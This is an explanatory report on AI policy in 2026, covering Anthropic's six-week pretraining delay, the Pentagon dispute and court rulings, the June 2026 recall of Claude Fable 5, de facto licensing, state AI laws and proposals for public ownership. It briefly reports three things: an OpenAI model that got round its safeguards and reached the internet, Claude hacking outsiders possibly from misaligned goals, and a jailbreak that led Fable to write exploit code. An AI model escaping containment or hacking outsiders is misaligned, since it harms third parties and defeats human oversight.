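On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the text-prediction stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

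CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) confuses this with a separate decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models.

A month earlier, Mowshowitz had found no willingness in Anthropic's prospectus to slow down alone. He understood the company's central business plan to be using AI to build better AI, and noted its warning that it would lose to rivals if this failed. The delay therefore went further than investors had reason to expect, which is to Anthropic's credit.

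However, the delay may not slow AI down much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's median model estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would have made the company's research 6% faster. A 42-day delay would then set that research back by about two and a half days. When training starts, the researchers can also use whatever they have discovered in the meantime.

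The six weeks could be worth far more than three days if better security stops a foreign government from stealing the weights. But Amodei presented the delay as an example of pacing the frontier, and by that measure it achieves little.

His other experiment may have a larger effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up as AI development accelerated, the waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

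Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, starting at 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is almost as good. That is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't independent support for Lifland's result.

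Amodei suggests two further ways for governments to slow development. They could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block new models until safety measures catch up. He prefers blocking models because it rewards developers for making safer technology. Lifland prefers limiting computing power. He thinks the science of judging whether a model is safe is so immature that decisions about which models to block would be disputed, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, none of Anthropic's voluntary measures is close to enough.

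Anthropic has not promised to delay again. Amodei says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but the company decides what would satisfy it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the next six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a blatant deception.

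A better way to check whether Anthropic really delayed pretraining is through METR and the other outside evaluators to whom it has given "employee-like access". If they could see when the company had originally planned to start and what its chips did instead, they could tell the public whether the delay was real.

### What the promises have cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. When Calvin published his complaints, Amodei responded by listing the company's sacrifices over the past year and argued that they far outweighed its failings.

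Willingness to lose money for safety is a good test of a developer's sincerity, because a company that cared only about money would seldom do it. Suppose a developer is equally likely to put safety ahead of profit or not. If it does, it has an 80% chance of delaying a risky model. If it doesn't, the chance is only 10%, because delays are expensive. Seeing a delay would then raise the probability that the developer puts safety first from 50% to about 89%. But a delay may also bring good publicity, reduce the risk of lawsuits and free up scarce chips. If those benefits increased the 10% chance to 60%, seeing a delay would raise the probability that the developer puts safety first to only about 57%.

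The table applies this test to the clearest cases.

| Decision | What the developer gave up | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies (September 2025) | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, by an executive's estimate | Goodwill in Washington; making its models harder to copy |
| Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners (April 2026) | Sales to other customers | Legal risk if criminals used it; too few chips to serve everyone |
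| OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models (September 2026) | Speed | A model had just got round its safeguards and reached the internet |
| Anthropic paused general releases (by November 2026) | Earlier launches of some models | Legal risk after the summer's break-ins |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining (November 2026) | At least six weeks | Reputation; an ordinary gap between training runs |

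Only the first row gives a figure for lost revenue. That loss was a bigger sacrifice than it looks next to Anthropic's current sales, because the company was much smaller in 2025. OpenAI's delay is the hardest to attribute to its mission, since almost any company would stop after a security failure like that. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but neither has put a dollar figure on it. There is also no figure for the two releases that OpenAI's safety committee delayed.

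Reputation is the explanation for careful conduct that is hardest to rule out, especially for Anthropic. Its responsible practices attract recruits and, by Amodei's account, sometimes customers. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company even lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. Looking careful is therefore worth money to Anthropic, which makes its careful decisions weaker evidence of good motives, though the public benefits from them either way.

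Mowshowitz gives Anthropic partial credit. He agrees that the items on Amodei's list were expensive and doesn't regard any of them as a "nefarious scheme", but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Calvin's list also contains things that no safety-minded company needed to do. For example, Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better.

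Anthropic has probably given up more for safety than a company interested only in profit would have. But these sacrifices are evidence only about its current leaders. Their successors could approve of its past delays and still train the next model on schedule, because Anthropic has not promised to delay it.

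## When governments decide

A government can make a developer do things the developer never promised to do. The table lists the main ways, with a recent example of each.

| Power | How it works | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | A large customer sets conditions for its money | The Pentagon demanded wider use of Anthropic's Claude |
| Blocking | Officials forbid a sale or an export | The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 |
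| Licensing | A developer needs permission before a release | OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until the White House was satisfied, which some critics call licensing |
| Investigating | Officials demand documents and can go to court | California investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and sued OpenAI |
| Legislating | Lawmakers give every large developer the same duties | California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 |
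| Owning | The state holds shares or runs the laboratory itself | The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 |

Buying has led to the most bitter dispute so far between a government and an AI developer, though it seems the mildest of these powers because either side can walk away from a contract.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The military used Claude for work such as analysing intelligence, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract.

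Anthropic's contracts had never covered fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or mass surveillance of people inside the United States. The department wanted to remove both exceptions.

Amodei thought current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves, an objection that better models might one day remove. He opposed mass domestic surveillance however well it worked, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. American law permits more such surveillance than people may assume, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A capable model could combine those records into a profile of almost anyone.

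The department argued that officials who answer to voters should choose among lawful uses. According to Common Dreams, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful purposes" and said no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. He also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's exceptions would have barely restricted the military, and the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier should have any say in how the military uses its technology.

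The department gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. It threatened to end the contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk. It also threatened to force Anthropic to drop its limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

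On the Thursday, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" (Fortune, 2026). Donald Trump accused the company of endangering troops and ordered the whole federal government to stop working with it. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic wanted to defend the country against autocratic adversaries such as China and Russia (Fortune, 2026).

The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as it had threatened to do. Governments normally worry about such risks when a foreign enemy could use a supplier to spy on them or sabotage their equipment. The label restricted the use of Claude by the military, and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

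### What rivals accepted

xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a progressive think tank.

OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but cited existing law and department policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons. These terms mostly prohibited what the law or the department already prohibited, whereas Anthropic had insisted on limits of its own. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

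The military therefore still had frontier models, and Anthropic's refusal probably changed who supplied them more than it changed what the military could do. It is still the clearest case of a developer refusing, on principle, something a powerful customer wanted. A company guided only by profit could have accepted OpenAI's terms and kept its largest government customer.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal designations. In San Francisco, federal judge Rita Lin struck down one of them on 27 August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government wanted to make an example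 of a company that had criticised it.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

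Both rulings could stand, because they concern different designations. Anthropic said after the second that it was considering further review.

The majority's concern about reliability was reasonable. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it won't refuse an order halfway through, and even a loyal supplier can be unreliable. But the Pentagon knew about the two exceptions and could have bought a different model. Henderson's reading fits that situation better, since a buyer can plan around a disclosed limit but not around secret sabotage.

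### If the roles were reversed

Each side defended a principle that its supporters might like less in other hands.

Suppose a future president wants to use a model to search commercially available data for gun owners who have attended protests. The developer's leaders are conservatives who find this tyrannical, but no law forbids it. If the government alone may choose among lawful uses, they have to help. This principle protects people only as well as the law does, and surveillance law was written before machines could analyze so much data at once.

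In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, and Ukraine's elected government had no way to overrule him. If a supplier may refuse whatever it thinks wrong, as Anthropic's principle holds, Musk was entitled to refuse. Yet not everyone who admired Amodei's refusal admired Musk's.

Amodei answers that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concern broad areas of use. Anthropic repeated this position after the talks failed. Musk's refusal concerned one operation, so it would not qualify as such an exception. The distinction helps, but a determined owner could evade it by announcing a broad rule, such as no use of the model against Russia.

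A company's right to refuse holds up better under the reversal than a government's right to punish the refusal, provided the government has a choice of suppliers. The government can buy a rival's model, perhaps a slightly worse one, and voters can object if they dislike what the government does. If only one company had a model that could stop a major attack, its refusal would amount to a private veto over national defence, which would be much harder to justify. Amodei also believes democracies must lead in AI, so he would presumably not want them to depend on one supplier's moral judgment.

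Congress could set rules for both disputed uses that would bind every company and every president. It could require agencies to get a warrant before analysing purchased data about Americans in bulk, and require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic and the Pentagon would then not have to settle these questions in contract negotiations.

### The recall of June 2026

The government also began to influence when developers could release their models. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

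Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with the government. The order stated that this section did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by shutting off both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way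 to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code. If that is right, recalling Fable did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the government did not publish its reasons for the order.

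The most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters about selling chips to particular Chinese buyers. An order covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

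Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Users regained access to Fable the next day.

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and the two whose restrictions were lifted, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its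 own AI.

### OpenAI's limited release

The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but did not order it to. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later the company released it only to selected partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were to be about 20 of them, and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

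OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed because this looked like the fastest route to a wide release, but that it didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default". The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level for hacking in its safety framework. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

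The delay lasted only twelve days, and some caution about a new hacking tool was reasonable. Defenders might have used the time to repair some flaws first. But nobody outside the talks could tell what OpenAI had to show to end the delay, or whether another developer would have to show the same.

### Licensing without published rules

The Center for American Progress argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. A developer that knows what happened to Anthropic will treat a government request as a condition. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's article, points out in a later piece for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), that the administration had still not published its framework by October. Outsiders therefore didn't know which models it covered, or whether a developer that joined could also share its models with foreign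 governments.

Critics with different politics both concluded that the government had in effect introduced licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as creating a licensing regime that was voluntary in name only. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model's release.

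"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure, though it may overstate how settled the system is. The evidence comes mostly from the treatment of two companies in one month, and only Anthropic received an order. Applicants for an ordinary licence also know what the test covers and how to appeal, whereas in June the developers had to obtain approval without knowing either.

This gives officials a lot of leverage. In the earlier example of a model that finds flaws in software, waiting six months costs shareholders $3.1 billion. An official who can impose or lift that delay without explanation could ask for almost anything worth less than $3.1 billion to the company, and the company would be rational to agree. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could begin with useful safety demands and move on to restrictions on speech. Conner imagines an administration secretly naming one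 political party a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules there might be none even if it had.

A supporter of the administration could reply that the government can't wait for Congress when a model is capable of breaking into banks. Conner partly agrees. He thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts. By contrast, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order's framework is sound but should have been mandatory. According to an article in Just Security, an administration couldn't make approval mandatory without authority from an existing law or a new one.

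Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. A company can prepare more easily for a strict rule than for a phone call from the commerce secretary, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry even began to miss the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

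### What the general laws require

Legislators in several places have already written rules that apply equally to all the large developers.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
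| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| European Union's AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks of the most capable models, keep them secure and report serious incidents |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law was the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits matter because most safety frameworks have had weak outside checks. An auditor could tell the public whether a company had followed its framework, though not necessarily whether the framework was strict enough.

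The fines are small compared with the money at stake. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. If the developer gained $3.1 billion by releasing a model early, that fine would take about 0.03% of the gain. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at the pace of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, still less than the $3.1 billion gain. A public finding that a company broke the law might cost it more than the fine, by helping victims sue or driving customers away.

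All four laws regulate developers' conduct, so a developer that existed only to make its owners rich could comply with every one of them. In the AI Act, "intended purpose" means the use for which a company supplies a particular system, such as screening job applicants. The Act bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation, but it does not say what purpose a developer should serve. It also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon even if both had been in Europe.

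Regulating what companies do, rather than why they do it, is mostly an advantage. An inspector can check whether a company reported a break-in within 72 hours, but can only guess whether its directors meant to benefit humanity. Companies with bad motives also have to follow the same rules as everyone else. Law can bind a developer to its purpose too, as the attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI does, but that was possible because OpenAI's founders had chosen to create a charity.

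In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to pre-empt or penalise state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), which expected the states to challenge any concrete steps. One stated reason for the order was that companies faced a patchwork of different rules, which does raise costs for those operating in every state. But in June 2026 the administration treated two companies differently within two weeks, under rules that neither could read, and that is harder to plan for than a patchwork.

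### A bill to ban superintelligence

A bill in Congress would go further and ban superintelligent AI, which several developers openly aim to build. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

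Suleyman's humanist superintelligence and Meta's "personal superintelligence" would presumably be illegal under such a law, however carefully the companies built them. Developers would remain free to choose any other purpose. The law's main difficulty is defining the precursor traits. If the definition is too narrow, a developer can avoid those traits until it is too late to stop, but a broad one would ban useful software. A November 2026 article in the magazine Reason argues that the bill is too broad and would criminalise today's AI.

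Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. This ban would restrict a method instead of a goal, and it might affect developers' daily work more, since they already use AI for a growing share of their research.

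### Public ownership

A government that owns an AI lab can choose the lab's purpose directly, but owning some shares isn't enough. The US government agreed to be a mostly passive investor in Intel, with no seat on the board. A 5% stake in OpenAI, which the company has proposed, would bring the government money but no control unless it came with special rights.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Under full nationalisation, the government could stop American developers from racing each other, and could guard the weights as it guards nuclear secrets. The president would set the purpose, within any limits Congress imposed, and that purpose would probably be national advantage.

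The Manhattan Project is a warning about how such a purpose can change. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When it was becoming clear in late 1944 that Germany wouldn't, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else carried on. In June 1945 a group of scientists urged the government to first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. Officials decided against it, and in August the United States used the bombs on Japan. Altman wanted the technology from his "Manhattan Project for AI" to belong to the world, but the US Army controlled the original project, and its scientists had little influence over how the government used the bombs.

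CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more attractive model for people who want AI to serve everyone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among others, has suggested something like it for AGI. CERN's founding convention of 1953 rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member state has one vote, and all of them must accept any amendment in writing. The convention meets the tests of a clear purpose better than any company's mission does, because it excludes tempting options, specifies who decides and is very hard to change. CERN has also produced public benefits that nobody planned, such as the World Wide Web, which a researcher there invented and whose software CERN gave away in 1993.

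But governments had little reason to break those rules, because particle physics seldom produces anything they can sell or fight with. A frontier model is useful for both commerce and war as soon as it exists. A laboratory that had to publish everything would have to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a virus. An AI version would need to drop or weaken CERN's promise of openness, as OpenAI did with its own, and member states would then have to decide who could use the models. Large contributors may not accept a one-country-one-vote rule for that decision, since it might give Malta as much say as Germany.

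Money would be a problem too. CERN costs well under $2 billion a year, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone spends on computing for research and future models.

ITER, an international fusion project in France, shows that rivals can work together, but slowly. China, Russia, the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006, and Russia remained a member after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The reactor was supposed to start working about ten years after the agreement, but its managers now expect research operations to begin in 2034.

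A 28-year delay in starting an international laboratory would be an advantage to people who think AI is moving too fast, but only if nobody else was building the same thing. If private developers kept their present pace, the laboratory's model would be out of date before the members had agreed on its purpose. Governments would therefore have to stop companies from training comparable models and check that other countries did the same. Any country able to train such a model would have to join or accept inspections, which at present means at least the United States and China.
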